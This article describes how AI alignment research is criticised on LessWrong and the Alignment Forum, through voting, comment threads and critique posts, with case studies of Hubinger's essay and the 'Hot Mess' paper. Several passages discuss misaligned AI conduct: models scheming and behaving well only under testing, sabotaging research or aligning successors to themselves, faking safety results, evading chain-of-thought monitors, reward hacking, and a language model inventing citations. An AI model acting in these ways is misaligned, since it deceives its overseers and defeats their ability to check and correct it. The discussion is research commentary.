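# Criticism of AI alignment research in forum comment threads, critique posts and annual reviews

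## The two forums and why alignment research is published there

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend. Alignment researchers publish at machine-learning conferences, on company blogs, and on two linked websites, LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, where they also criticise each other's work in the open. They do this in comment threads (the branching public replies under a post), in critique posts, written mainly to criticise a result, a paper or a whole line of research, and in the Annual Review, in which people nominate, review and vote on older LessWrong posts each year. None of this is peer review in the usual sense, where an editor or committee chooses experts who can stop or delay publication.

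The alignment problem can arise when a company trains a coding model by rewarding it each time its code passes a set of tests. The company wants working software, but training may produce a model whose code passes those tests and fails at everything else, because such code earns the same reward. An engineer who reads the code can catch this and correct the training. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at the AI company Anthropic that stress-tests alignment methods, argues that AI developers have so far faced only cases that people can check like this. He expects the real difficulty later, when a model's work is too complex for people to judge, or when a model behaves well under testing for the wrong reasons.

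A research agenda is a set of connected projects that share assumptions about how to achieve alignment. One such agenda builds "model organisms", a term borrowed from biology, where the fruit fly is an example. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* describes how researchers construct artificial settings in which a real model misbehaves, see how hard the misbehaviour is to produce, and test remedies whose success they can measure. The agenda assumes that deliberately produced misalignment resembles misalignment that arises by accident. If it doesn't, even sound experiments could reveal little about the systems people worry about.

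### From one research group's site to a shared forum

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded LessWrong, the older of the two sites, in 2009 as a forum on human rationality. According to the *New User's Guide to LessWrong*, one of his ulterior motives was to help people think about AI by improving their reasoning. AI has since become the site's largest subject. Lightcone Infrastructure, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, runs LessWrong and the Alignment Forum and pays for them mostly with donations.

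The Alignment Forum replaced the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum, a site that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group Yudkowsky co-founded, had from about 2015. The old site focused on agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealised reasoners and decision-makers, which is only one of several approaches to alignment. In *Announcing AlignmentForum.org Beta*, posted on 10 July 2018, the LessWrong team explained that the old site was awkward to maintain and hard for new researchers to join, and that people working on other approaches needed to be in the same conversation. The team also thought that researchers had some needs "best met with a semi-private forum". The finished site opened on 29 October 2018 and took over the old forum's content. In *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum*, the launch notice on MIRI's website, Oliver Habryka (2018) wrote that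 one core goal was to make it easier for newcomers to start technical work.

The founders explained why they chose a forum over a journal in a passage of their launch FAQ, which the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki entry *AI Alignment Forum* reproduces. They wrote that two decades earlier they might have invested heavily in a conference or a journal. With the internet available, they thought a forum's "much faster and more comprehensive forms of peer-review" were a more promising way for a young field to settle its standards and methods. A later version of the FAQ, *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, with text from 2021, is more specific, citing immediate publication, links that anyone can share, and "distributed rating of quality", which the team equates with peer review.

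Review on a forum can be fast, since a post goes up at once and the first objection can follow within the hour. But it may not be comprehensive, because a journal editor has to find someone to read a submission, while forum readers choose how much scrutiny to give a post and may give it none.

Researchers had their own reasons to post on the forums. The site's developers estimated that in 2017 a newcomer needed perhaps 200 hours of reading to understand the field from public writing, and a few researchers exchanged much of what mattered in conversation. Rohin Shah of DeepMind judged in 2020 that the Forum had raised the field's teaching material "from 0.1 to 3 out of 10". Rob Bensinger of MIRI wrote in 2021 that LessWrong had made him more willing to publish dialogues that had previously stayed private. Paul Christiano, one of the field's best-known researchers, published his influential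 essay *What Failure Looks Like* only on the Alignment Forum, although he had a blog. Lightcone gathered this testimony while asking for donations, so it leans towards satisfied users, but it shows why researchers would post half-finished work that journals would not have published.

The first members also wanted to discuss method. During the open beta, the team asked 34 early users to rate, from 1 to 5, how often they would like to see various kinds of post. Informal discussion of research methods and background assumptions, including why people pursue one agenda over another, scored 4.1, just below new theoretical research (4.4) and new machine-learning research (4.2).

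### Who may post, and how a comment crosses over

Anyone can open a LessWrong account, but moderators assess each new user's first post or comment before it appears, and may reject it and explain why. The *New User's Guide* warns that standards are particularly high for newcomers writing about AI, and asks them to show that they know the earlier discussion of their subject.

The Alignment Forum is far more selective. In 2021 it had between 50 and 100 members, who could post and comment without review. The administrators were likely to offer membership only after several existing members had become excited about someone's work, so working on alignment for a living was not enough. The Forum therefore vets researchers much more than their papers. An independent board, with representatives of the main alignment organisations, oversees major decisions.

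The two sites share one database. When a member posts on the Alignment Forum, the post automatically appears on LessWrong too, where any user can reply. Members' comments appear on both sites. A non-member's comment stays on LessWrong unless a member or an administrator promotes it to the Alignment Forum. The commenter can then join the discussion of that comment there and vote on Forum content, but does not become a full member. Since August 2021, non-members have also been able to submit material directly to the Forum, and they usually wait a few days for a decision.

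Under this arrangement, an outsider with a good objection can reach the researchers concerned, but only if someone already inside approves. Some LessWrong users disliked this from the first day. "Please at least hide our lack of worth from us", one of them wrote under the beta announcement.

### Karma and agreement votes

Readers vote posts and comments up or down, and the resulting score is called karma. The official advice is to vote up what you want to see more of and down what you want to see less of. Karma affects how prominently the site displays a post or comment, and each user has a running karma total from their own posts and comments.

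Votes from users with more karma count for more. On the scale described by the LessWrong developer jimrandomh and colleagues, an ordinary vote is worth 1 point from a new user and 2 points from a user with 1,000 karma. Users can also cast a strong vote by holding the button down. A strong vote is worth 1 point from a user with no karma, 6 points at 1,000 karma, 10 at 25,000 and a maximum of 16 at 500,000. Two strong votes from users with 25,000 karma therefore change a score by 20 points, as do ordinary votes from twenty new users, and a reader can't tell from the score which happened.

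The developers defend weighting votes by karma, arguing that elsewhere on the internet new users swamp the voting whenever something becomes popular. But the weighting also gives people who earned their karma by pleasing the regulars the most say in what everyone else sees.

The Alignment Forum keeps a separate score, which LessWrong displays next to ordinary karma, marked with the Greek letter omega. Only members and people whose contributions the Forum has accepted can affect it. The score was meant to track what technical researchers think of a piece, independent of the wider readership's opinion.

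In mid-2022 LessWrong added agreement votes to comments, so that readers could record whether they agreed with a comment separately from whether they wanted to see it. Agreement votes don't affect a comment's place on the page or its writer's karma, and posts don't have them. The separation is useful to critics because high karma with negative agreement shows that readers found a comment worth their time but didn't believe it. Users were divided about the feature. One wanted agreement to count towards ranking because he preferred to recommend comments he thought were true. Someone replied that a page that puts the audience's existing beliefs at the top is close to an echo chamber. Another user had already seen a single vote take a comment's agreement score to minus ten, because agreement votes are weighted, as karma votes are.

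### How much activity there is

LessWrong had 4.2 million users and 22 million page views in 2025, according to Lightcone's Google Analytics figures. That was nearly twice as many users as in earlier years. Between 2017 and 2024, people added roughly 30,000 posts and 100,000 comments. In November 2025 alone they published 748 posts, but more than a quarter came from a writing residency whose participants had to publish every day. These figures cover the whole site, including much that has nothing to do with AI.

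Counts for the Alignment Forum are older and much smaller. By its third anniversary, in 2021, several hundred researchers had contributed about 2,000 posts and 9,000 comments, an average of between four and five comments per post.

### What a reader sees on one page

For example, Hubinger's November 2025 essay opens with a note that it is a public version of a document he wrote for colleagues at Anthropic about a month earlier. He thanks 19 people for discussion and comments, so readers he chose had informally reviewed the work before it was published. The full text follows. On GreaterWrong, an alternative interface to the same content, a list below the essay shows the date and score of later posts and comments that link to it, up to June 2026.

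In the comments, one critic challenged an aside in which Hubinger called it "a pretty close call" whether the model Claude 3 Opus would reach better values after ideal reflection than a typical human would. The critic estimated that Anthropic had come no more than one millionth of the way to such a result. Hubinger answered that much depends on how one sets up the imagined reflection, and the two argued about this over several replies.

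A second commenter thought the whole essay too gloomy, arguing that each aligned model can help align its slightly smarter successor. Hubinger replied that AI progress is exponential, so the gap between one model and the next keeps widening and each step gets harder. A third person, who had worked on an index of AI capabilities, asked Hubinger what units he was using.

If capability multiplies by a fixed factor r with each model, the gap between neighbouring models grows in proportion to capability, but on a logarithmic scale the gap is always log r. The data do not show which scale measures the difficulty of oversight. The third commenter pointed out that the capabilities index and scores from head-to-head comparisons of models had both been rising in roughly a straight line. Hubinger granted that the measurement was tricky, but he still found one exponential trend persuasive, the growing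 length of the tasks that AI systems can complete. He added that revenue from AI was also growing exponentially. They left the question unresolved.

### Criticism of detail and criticism of worth

The question about units is a criticism of detail, which is an argument that a particular proof, experiment, definition or inference is wrong. It applies to one step in Hubinger's reasoning, and a reader can accept it and still share his worries about the future.

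Criticism of worth is an argument that a piece of work does not address the problem that matters, even if its claims are correct. Nate Soares of MIRI made this kind of criticism in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), where he wrote that almost nobody was working on the technical challenges that seemed to him most central and unavoidable. A researcher could not answer him by showing that their results were correct.

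The two kinds of criticism call for different evidence. Someone who criticizes a detail can usually point to the faulty line, and the author can fix it or show that it is correct. Questioning the worth of the research requires arguing about what future AI systems will be like and what difficulties they will bring. Alignment researchers disagree about both, and no experiment on present models can fully settle either.

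## How much of the criticism is on the forums and how much is elsewhere

Nobody has counted the criticism of alignment research, so any estimate of how much is on the forums has to start from counts of the research itself. These counts are a rough guide to where the criticism appears, because forum posts get comments on the forum and conference papers get reviews. Going by them, the forums seem to be the main public venue for arguing about theoretical agendas, but probably not for criticising experiments.

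### The 2022 count

Kirchner, Smith and colleagues gathered about 6,000 pieces of writing on alignment for *Understanding AI alignment research* (2022). The largest group was 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum, followed by 1,326 posts from blogs and personal websites, 707 papers from the preprint server arXiv, 582 wiki entries, 494 transcripts of talks and interviews, 420 newsletter summaries, 372 other reports and articles, and 23 books. They also downloaded about 28,000 LessWrong posts, but used them only as a baseline.

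On these figures, the Forum had three posts for every preprint. However, the team collected the two groups differently. They took everything on the Forum except event notices, but for preprints they extended a bibliography from 2020 by hand. When they plotted the results, the number of preprints seemed to drop sharply after 2019, and the team suspected they had missed some.

To check, they trained a classifier to tell the alignment preprints they already had from other AI papers those preprints cited. They ran it on arXiv's AI section and kept every paper that scored above 75%, which added 4,621 papers. With these included, the drop disappeared and preprints grew as fast as Forum posts.

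With the additions, preprints outnumber Forum posts by more than two to one. This ratio isn't safe to rely on either, because the classifier was only moderately accurate.

 

The classifier scored 0.75 on the standard test, meaning that when given one alignment paper and one ordinary AI paper, it ranked the alignment paper higher three times out of four. Many of the 4,621 papers may therefore have little to do with alignment. Either venue could be the larger one in the 2022 data, depending on how much one trusts the classifier.

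The split by subject is clearer. Kirchner and colleagues used a language model to turn each title and abstract into numbers representing its meaning, then used an algorithm to sort them into five clusters. Theoretical work, including agent foundations and the study of human values, was mostly on the Forum, while applied work on language models and on agents trained by trial and error was mostly on arXiv.

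The forum version of the study, *A descriptive, not prescriptive, overview of current AI Alignment Research*, describes the foundations work as insular and poorly connected to the applied work. Stuart Armstrong had 154 of the 988 articles in the foundations cluster, Scott Garrabrant had 95 and Abram Demski had 94. Critics of this work in 2022 were often addressing one of a few people, who were on the Forum.

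These figures are out of date. The team downloaded the posts for its analysis on 21 March 2022, just before the surge in LessWrong's AI posts that, according to *So, geez there's a lot of AI content these days* (2022), began that April. The count also predates most of the growth in conference papers.

### Newer counts of papers

For *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) used a language model to classify 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences by title and abstract. Safety papers rose from 34 (0.5% of the total) in 2020 to 1,282 (6.4%) in 2025. Silva's definition of safety includes misuse as well as alignment, so the number of alignment papers is smaller.

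If three reviewers assessed each paper, as is common at such conferences, they wrote about 3,800 reviews of the safety papers accepted in 2025, plus others for the papers they rejected. The Alignment Forum had about 9,000 comments in total by its third anniversary. These counts cover different years, and many of the comments aren't critical, but conference reviewing is clearly not a minor source of criticism.

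In another count, limited to the machine-learning conferences ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, safety papers made up 8.3% of those accepted at ICLR and ICML in 2026. The conferences cover the field unevenly. Of 2,328 safety papers since 2019, 657 were about interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and 457 were about training models to behave as intended. Only 27 were about agent foundations, nine about control (getting useful work safely from a model that may be trying to subvert its overseers) and five about model organisms. Conference reviewers can do little to test these last three agendas if they rarely see them, although the count leaves out workshop papers and preprints.

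Most of the growth in conference papers comes from outside the organisations whose staff post on the forums. In 2026, only 150 of the 954 safety papers with available full text had an identifiable link to a known safety organisation or funder. That figure is a minimum, because the search covered a fixed list of organisations, but many of the remaining researchers may never have had a reason to read LessWrong.

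Neither count includes forum posts. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of peer-reviewed safety research, also leaves out both forums, though it calls them central platforms "within certain communities". Volunteers at StampyAI, an AI safety information project, have continued to maintain the 2022 dataset, but nobody appears to have used recent data to repeat its comparison of posts and papers.

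Publishing more papers also doesn't necessarily mean more checking. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes a pilot study that found no independent verification in any of the alignment papers it covered. The papers did best at stating their own limitations. A reviewer can find a flaw in an argument without rerunning the experiment, but some errors show up only when someone tries to reproduce the result.

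### Preprints, laboratory blogs and social media

Researchers also criticise each other in papers. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* sorts about 800 links into research agendas and lists known critiques of most of them. The team looked for critiques by following links between LessWrong posts, checking Google Scholar citations and searching by hand. They found technical critiques "somewhat rare" and thought they had probably missed many.

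For some agendas, the listed critiques are research papers. In chain-of-thought monitoring, for example, overseers read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Critics ran experiments to test whether that reasoning reflects how the model reached its answer. Although an essay can raise this doubt, an experiment is needed to show how often the written reasoning differs from the actual process.

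Critics from outside the alignment community publish in their own venues. Silva counted conference papers to argue that safety research leaves out racial harm by concentrating on catastrophic risks. This criticism concerns the worth of the research, and it builds on academic work that developed independently of the forums. Christopher Summerfield and colleagues also published *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) as a preprint, which compares research on scheming AI with the search for language in apes. Arb Research lists it as a criticism of several kinds of evaluation, on the grounds that researchers attribute too many human traits to models.

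AI companies publish some research on their own websites, but they can still use LessWrong to reach critics. OpenAI's *Hello World* introduces the company's alignment blog as a "lab notebook" for work too early or too narrow for a full paper, and says the company wants feedback on it. Naomi Bashkansky of OpenAI announced the blog on LessWrong on 1 December 2025, and the announcement drew 11 comments, according to LessWrong's ranking of that month's posts.

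Counts of papers easily miss research published on websites. A commenter on *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020*, a post presenting a database of papers, asked about two websites that publish interpretability research. The database's creator found that it was missing two papers from one site and everything from the other.

Criticism on social media is even harder to measure. Arb Research searched a year of Twitter for research but mostly left out critiques on social networks. Some researchers may make their sharpest objections there, but there is no count of how many do.

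### Comments on drafts

A good deal of criticism never becomes public. In a LessWrong discussion about reviewing alignment work, Rohin Shah said that he was optimistic about some areas of research, but that this work was usually in papers and he gave their authors feedback in private. He estimated that making the feedback public would take perhaps ten times as much work, because he would have to write for people with very different backgrounds and would hold himself to a higher standard.

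If that estimate holds for other researchers, they could comment on ten drafts privately in the time it takes to comment on one in public. Shah also wrote public criticism, including several technical reviews of forum posts in the previous six months or so. He guessed that these reviews had little value for anyone except the posts' authors, which gives him even less reason to do the extra work of criticizing in public.

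Another participant said that reviewers have sometimes already discussed a post in detail in a private Google document before it appears. The first readers of Hubinger's essay also saw it in private. A post with few comments may therefore have already received a lot of criticism that readers cannot see.

Arb Research sought feedback on its own review privately and also posted it on LessWrong. The team asked 10 friends to read a draft of about 80 pages, and later asked 50 technical researchers to look quickly at the parts they knew best. LessWrong's December listing showed nine comments on the review.

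One public comment nevertheless caught serious errors in the review's coverage of research by the company AE Studio. The commenter, who was connected with the company, reported that three titles listed as its work did not exist, although the links led to real work under other names. A listed critique of the company did not exist at all, and its web address was an obvious placeholder. The commenter suspected that a language model had invented the titles and the critique. Arb Research had used language models for limited tasks and said it had monitored the results closely. The team corrected the titles and removed the critique. Private readers may have improved the draft in many ways, but these errors remained until someone with direct knowledge saw the published version.

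### Where critiques of seven agendas first appeared

The table below lists one critique for each of seven agendas. Six come from Arb Research's lists, chosen because each is a standalone piece about its agenda and it is clear where it first appeared. The lists don't rank critiques by citations, so these are well-known examples but may not be the most cited. The seventh, on learning from human feedback, is included because it goes against the claim that the forums are the main venue.

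Lawrence Chan and colleagues examined natural abstractions, the idea that different minds tend to arrive at the same basic concepts. David Matolcsi reviewed infra-Bayesianism, a mathematical theory of how an agent should reason when it cannot describe its world exactly. Marius Hobbhahn wrote about debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides in front of a human judge. Andrew Dickson wrote about guaranteed safe AI, which aims to prove mathematically that a system's outputs meet a safety specification.

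Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, questioned whether interpretability could reliably expose a deceptive model. Thomas Heap and colleagues tested sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activity into recognisable concepts, on networks with random weights. Stephen Casper and colleagues surveyed the limits of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train a model on people's judgements of its answers.

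| Agenda | Critique | First venue | Did a paper follow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural abstractions | Chan and colleagues, 2023 | Forums | None known |
| Infra-Bayesianism | Matolcsi, 2023 | Forums | None known |
| Debate | Hobbhahn, 2022 | Forums | None known |
| Guaranteed safe AI | Dickson, 2024 | Forums | None known |
| Interpretability | Nanda, 2025 | Forums | None known |
| Sparse autoencoders | Heap and colleagues, 2025 | Preprint | Already a paper |
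| Learning from human feedback | Casper and colleagues, 2023 | Preprint | Yes, in a peer-reviewed journal |

Seven hand-picked cases can illustrate a pattern but can't show how common it is. The sample also leans towards the forums, because Arb Research found some of its critiques by following LessWrong links. Even so, critics often seem to publish where the work they criticise appeared. Natural abstractions and infra-Bayesianism developed largely in forum posts, and their critics replied in posts too. Learning from human feedback is a standard industry method with a large academic literature, and Casper and colleagues criticised it in a paper.

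Interpretability fits this pattern less well, because it has hundreds of conference papers and Nanda still made his case on the forums. An essay was enough for him to question what the whole field could achieve, but Heap and colleagues needed an experiment to answer a narrower question about one tool.

Most public criticism of theoretical agendas therefore seems to be on the forums, as does much of the argument among alignment researchers about which work is worth doing. The forums do not host most of the criticism of experimental details, much of which appears in conference reviews and other papers, or most of the criticism of the field's priorities by outsiders. Private comments on drafts could contain more criticism than all of these, but almost nobody except the people who write and receive them would know.

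## How comment threads and quick rebuttals test a claim

An established user's post appears on LessWrong as soon as they publish it. Readers who see a problem reply underneath, and others reply to them, so each objection gets its own branch of comments. Votes move the objection up or down the page. The author may answer, concede, edit the post or stay silent. The discussion ends when people stop replying, and no editor decides who was right.

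Moderators can curate a post, which recommends it to the whole site, and this is the closest thing to a verdict. The moderator who curated Hubinger's *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* praised him for checking old arguments about AI risk against several years of evidence, but did not take a side in the disputes in the comments.

No editor makes an author answer objections in a comment thread, so how well the thread tests a claim depends on who comments and whether the author thinks the commenters deserve an answer.

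### The argument over one millionth

Hubinger's essay drew about 100 comments. One of the sharpest exchanges was about his aside on Claude 3 Opus's values after ideal reflection. The critic in that exchange used the figure of one millionth, borrowed from an old joke about BACON, an early program that looked for patterns in scientific data. When someone asked Herbert Simon, one of BACON's creators, how many scientific lifetimes a five-hour run represented, he said probably not more than one. The writer Douglas Hofstadter later remarked that he would have said one millionth.

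The number was therefore an analogy, and Evan Hubinger asked the critic to clarify it. If Claude would defer ethical questions to some process for working out what humans want, he asked, do its own extrapolated values count as human values? The critic answered that, by that standard, a rock with "just ask Evan" written on it would do even better than Claude. Hubinger agreed, to the extent that a rock can have values at all. He added that the point of his essay was that Claude's good behaviour today shouldn't make people confident about later models. The critic had read the essay as more hopeful than that, and had taken the aside as part of the reason for hope.

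The critic then estimated that if the reflection process may consult outside sources, Opus 3 would need about 30 extra bits of information to match humanity, because those bits could encode an instruction to work out what humanity wants. GPT-2, a much older and weaker model, would need 31. By this accounting, everything that separates the two models, including Anthropic's alignment training, accounts for one bit. The critic's figure of one millionth referred to a stricter process that uses only Opus 3's own preferences, and the critic expected none of those to end up where human values would.

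So the two had been partly answering different questions. Hubinger was taking into account Claude's willingness to defer to people, and the critic was asking what Claude would want without them. The exchange clarified the disagreement, but nobody can run either version of the process, so the thread couldn't test the claim further. When someone asked for reasons, the critic sketched them briefly, said the full argument wouldn't fit in a comment and recommended some reading. Hubinger left the aside in the essay.

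### Whether each model can help align the next

The second argument made more progress because Adrià, the commenter who thought that each aligned model could help align its successor, cited experimental data. In the experiment, people worked with an AI assistant on questions they could not answer well on their own, and together they did better than either the people or the assistant alone. He took this as evidence that weaker supervisors could oversee a stronger system.

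One reader objected that the pair did well because people and AI models were good at different things, and that the advantage should disappear once models are better than people at everything. Adrià answered that the experiment was meant to show people getting better at supervising, and that the results were very encouraging, "though of course it could stop working". The reader also asked whether the assistants had learned from experts' answers. If so, their training had given them expert knowledge, and no such experts will exist for a system that knows more than anyone.

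Someone who had worked on a follow-up to the experiment then joined the discussion. On a test of general knowledge, participants who went beyond a single exchange with the assistant were significantly less likely to answer correctly. This is consistent with participants using the assistant mainly when they were unsure and otherwise trusting themselves. On a reading test, the model had seen the full story and the participants had not, but the participants were better readers. In the first transcript the commenter opened, the model proposed an answer, the participant asked for the passage it was based on, and the passage supported a different answer.

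The experiment's result still holds after these criticisms, but it supports a much weaker conclusion. People in the experiment added a skill that the 2022 models lacked, which is weak evidence about supervising a model that isn't missing any skills.

Hubinger argued in reply to Adrià that a misaligned model could commit sabotage without being able to seize power. If its developer used it to design the next model, it could align that model to itself. He also reported from experience that Anthropic still relied heavily on people reviewing models' behaviour to catch alignment problems. Adrià called this a fair point that should lower confidence in his own view, though he had expected it.

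Hubinger qualified a claim in response to another objection. He had doubted that reading a model's written reasoning would help much against sabotage. The commenter who had asked about units replied that a technique can be useful even if a model could sometimes evade it. Hubinger explained that he had only given a one-sentence summary. He thought the method was useful where a model has to write out its steps, but said a saboteur might only need to flip the sign on some experiments. Someone else pointed out that careful cross-checking would force the saboteur to plan more, and that this planning might then be visible.

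In his last long comment in that exchange, Adrià listed the assumptions his view depended on, including that the values of successive models don't drift arbitrarily far apart and that models that seem aligned don't fake safety results without leaving traces in their reasoning. He still rejected the idea that the gap between models keeps growing, and he asked readers not to hold it against Hubinger if he didn't reply again. Neither man persuaded the other, but the thread contains specific claims that readers can check in a few years.

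### How readers voted on Adrià's objection

Adrià's long first comment went through Hubinger's essay point by point. At one stage it had 2 karma from 19 votes, so voters were split.

A commenter called Jacques thought this reflected badly on the readers. Jacques wrote that the comment had taken effort and had value, and that people who disagreed so strongly should make themselves write a rebuttal. Another user thought a score of 2 was roughly right. This user would perhaps have raised it to 6 but would have been sad to see it at 20, because the comment was tiring to engage with. The user also defended silent downvoting in general, arguing that votes let readers give a judgement without "huge amounts of explanatory labor".

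Adrià mostly sided with the second user. He admitted the comment was too long and suggested he should have listed a few possible points of real disagreement instead. He also said LessWrong had been kind to him, and that he would have expected such a critique to get a heavily negative score anywhere else.

Hubinger called the comment great and answered it in detail despite its low score. But Adrià couldn't tell from the votes which of his dozen or so arguments readers found weak, or whether they had only found him tiring, so he had to ask.

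Jacques also mistakenly thought Hubinger should have credited Adrià with inspiring the essay. Hubinger quickly replied in the thread that Adrià hadn't inspired it, and promised to add the note about its origins that now opens the essay.

### A fast rebuttal of the "hot mess" paper

Comments can also test research that first appeared elsewhere. In early 2026, Hägele, Gema and colleagues asked in *The Hot Mess of AI* whether very capable AI systems would fail by steadily pursuing a wrong goal or by behaving erratically. They did the research in a fellowship programme at Anthropic and published a blog post and a Twitter thread with the paper.

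They gave each model the same questions many times, usually at least 30, and split its errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

A model that gives the same wrong answer every time has only bias. If its answers scatter, it also has variance. The team defined incoherence as variance divided by total error, so it runs from 0, when all errors are consistent, to 1, when all are inconsistent.

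Errors became more incoherent the longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took. The effect of size was less clear. In one model family, larger models made more consistent errors on easy questions and less consistent errors on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. The team concluded that future failures might look more like industrial accidents than the pursuit of a hidden goal.

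RobertM published *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* on LessWrong on 4 February 2026. He admitted that he had rushed the rebuttal because he wanted it out soon, and he wished it were less snarky.

RobertM objected to the definition of incoherence with the example of a model that has a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Its squared bias is a trillionth, so variance makes up all but about a billionth of the error, and the model counts as almost perfectly incoherent. Yet its total error is tiny, and it might be extremely capable. He argued that ordinary readers would hear "incoherent" and imagine a confused machine that could not carry out a plan.

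One of the paper's authors later replied that such a model would still be safer than one with consistent errors, because its mistakes would not all be in the same direction. He also accused RobertM of confusing how often a model fails with what its failures look like. In his view, companies are working hard to reduce total error, but hardly at all on the balance between bias and variance. His reply is a fair defence of the measure, but it doesn't answer the complaint about the word.

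### The critic gets corrected too

RobertM had first written that larger models were *more* coherent in almost every experiment. A commenter, David Johnston, told him this was false. Anthropic's Sonnet 4 was more coherent than two smaller OpenAI models on some tasks and less coherent on others, and the larger Opus 4 was less coherent than Sonnet 4 on one task. RobertM called his sentence sloppy and changed it to say that coherence stayed the same or increased in most experiments. He credited Johnston in a note at the top of the post.

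Johnston had also made two mistakes, both of which he admitted. He had cited an illustration as if it contained data, and he had mistaken RobertM for Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI.

Even the corrected sentence depended on which settings one counts. The author who replied pointed to a figure with three settings and said that in two of them the more intelligent systems made errors that were less coherent. One was a survey in which people ranked animals, organisations and AI models by intelligence and coherence, and RobertM had already dismissed it as unserious. In the other, the team trained small models to imitate a mathematical procedure for finding the lowest point of a curve. RobertM thought this irrelevant as well, because a small model that strays from the procedure lacks ability and has no wrong goal. Anyone who rejects both settings is left with only the third, where the result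 was mixed.

Johnston thought RobertM was too quick to dismiss the imitation experiment. As the models in it grew, bias fell faster than variance, which suggests that they learned the right target before they could reach it reliably. If the same holds for powerful AI, it is more likely to fail through confusion than by competently pursuing a wrong goal. But Johnston thought a well-calibrated paper would have called the result "extremely weak evidence" about much more capable systems.

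The author trusted such evidence more. He wrote that measurements on small systems often extrapolate well to large ones, and he expected them to predict the failures of a superintelligent system better than thought experiments would. He did not expect to convince RobertM. By this point they were arguing about what counts as evidence on future AI rather than about the experiments, so more results of the same kind would not have settled the disagreement.

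### What the authors changed

In his first reply, an author agreed with several of the criticisms. He conceded that "coherence" had caused a lot of confusion, suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more exact name, and promised to revise the paper and the blog post. He later wrote that the blog post had new wording and apologised for the old wording. He explained that the team had written the post much more hastily than the paper, although more people would probably read the post. But he still thought RobertM was wrong about the paper.

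RobertM quoted the blog post's original list of implications, so readers can compare it with the version Hägele and colleagues now have online.

| Original heading | Revised heading |
|---|---|
| "Variance dominates on complex tasks" | "Errors are variance dominated on long tasks" |
| "Scale doesn't imply supercoherence" | "Scale doesn't imply errors will be more coherent" |
| "This shifts alignment priorities" | "We should worry relatively more about reward hacking" |
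| "Unpredictability is still dangerous" | "Limitations of our framework" |

The last and largest change concerns RobertM's complaint that the paper assumed away models that scheme, meaning models that behave well under testing while hiding other goals. The author answered that a schemer's failures would be consistent, so they would count as bias. RobertM explained to Johnston that he worried a schemer wouldn't show those failures while anyone was measuring. Both points can be right, and the revised post now concedes that the method limits what researchers can confidently measure about hidden objectives.

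The paper changed less. Its abstract now uses the term "error-incoherence" but still includes the claim that "in several settings, larger, more capable models are more incoherent than smaller models". RobertM had called that sentence technically true but misleading, and the authors evidently disagreed.

One commenter had read only the blog post, and another had not even skimmed the paper. The first still made the good point that researchers often give a technical quantity an everyday name and then draw conclusions about the everyday thing. Another reader observed that a skilled game player may choose moves at random on purpose, and would then look incoherent by this measure however well they played.

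Someone else thought the main finding trivial, since harder tasks cause more mistakes and nobody expects them to cause more scheming. Hägele and colleagues partly answer this objection by comparing different attempts at the same question, so the question's difficulty can't explain the result. They found more incoherence in the longer attempts, even though accuracy was about the same.

Two more critiques followed as separate posts. *Another short critique of the Anthropic “Hot Mess” paper* set the framing aside and argued that the experiments left the conclusion underdetermined. *The “Hot Mess” paper conflates three distinct failure modes* called the finding important but argued for splitting incoherence into at least three problems with different causes and remedies.

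### How long it took

The dates below come from the publications themselves and from a copy of the thread saved on 12 February, so several are only limits.

| Step | Date in 2026 | Distance from the rebuttal |
|---|---|---|
| Paper appears as a preprint | January | 4 to 34 days before |
| Anthropic's blog post | February | At most 3 days before |
| RobertM's rebuttal | 4 February | |
| RobertM's correction after Johnston's comment | By 12 February | At most 8 days after |
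| First reply from an author | By 12 February | At most 8 days after |
| Apology and revised blog post | Apparently after 12 February | More than 8 days after |

Authors usually wait weeks for their first conference reviews and months for a decision, and journals can take longer. Within about eight days, this thread had produced a serious objection, a correction to that objection and a promise from the authors to revise their work.

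The machine-learning conference ICLR had already reviewed *The Hot Mess of AI*, and the abstract it lists uses the plain word "incoherence". The reviewers may have questioned the word, but it stayed in the abstract, whereas forum readers rejected it. The comparison isn't quite fair to the conference, because its reviewers don't assess blog posts or Twitter threads, where RobertM found the worst exaggerations. Forum readers could check those too, and they are the version of the research that most people would see.

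Unlike a forum, a conference can reject papers and keep reviewers' names secret. ICLR (2026) rejected every paper in which it had confirmed invented references, and gave authors a way to appeal. But its anonymity failed during the 2026 discussion period, when somebody exploited a flaw in the reviewing software and released the identities of many authors and reviewers. Reports of threats, harassment and attempted collusion followed, and some reviewers felt pressure to change their scores. RobertM and Johnston argued in public from the start, so anyone could check their exchange, but a junior researcher might hesitate to write such things about Anthropic under a recognisable name.

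### Authors who shut out a critic, and automatic rate limits

LessWrong gives authors some control over who can comment on their posts, including the power to ban a particular user. Without this power, an author who dreads one persistent critic may stop posting. But it also lets authors remove objections from the place where readers are most likely to look for them.

A long comment headed *alleged local norms of telling the truth even on awkward social matters* accepts this as a practical compromise, as long as the critic can still write a separate post. Someone had argued that authors might feel obliged to answer those posts too, and leave the site anyway. The commenter replied that the purpose of intellectual discourse is to change readers' minds about which posts are any good.

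In 2023 the LessWrong team also introduced automatic rate limits, which restrict how often heavily downvoted users can post or comment. According to *Automatic Rate Limiting on LessWrong*, the limits depend on a user's total karma, their karma from the last month, and the net karma of their last 20 posts and comments. Users' votes for themselves don't count.

Some users feared that voters could use rate limits to silence people. One critic in *Rate limiting as a mod tool* imagined going through users' profiles, finding people whose last five comments had earned little karma, and strongly downvoting all five comments. Five strong votes from a user with 25,000 karma would take away 50 points. Someone replied that other readers would often vote the comments back up, but agreed that one person's votes shouldn't be enough to restrict an established user.

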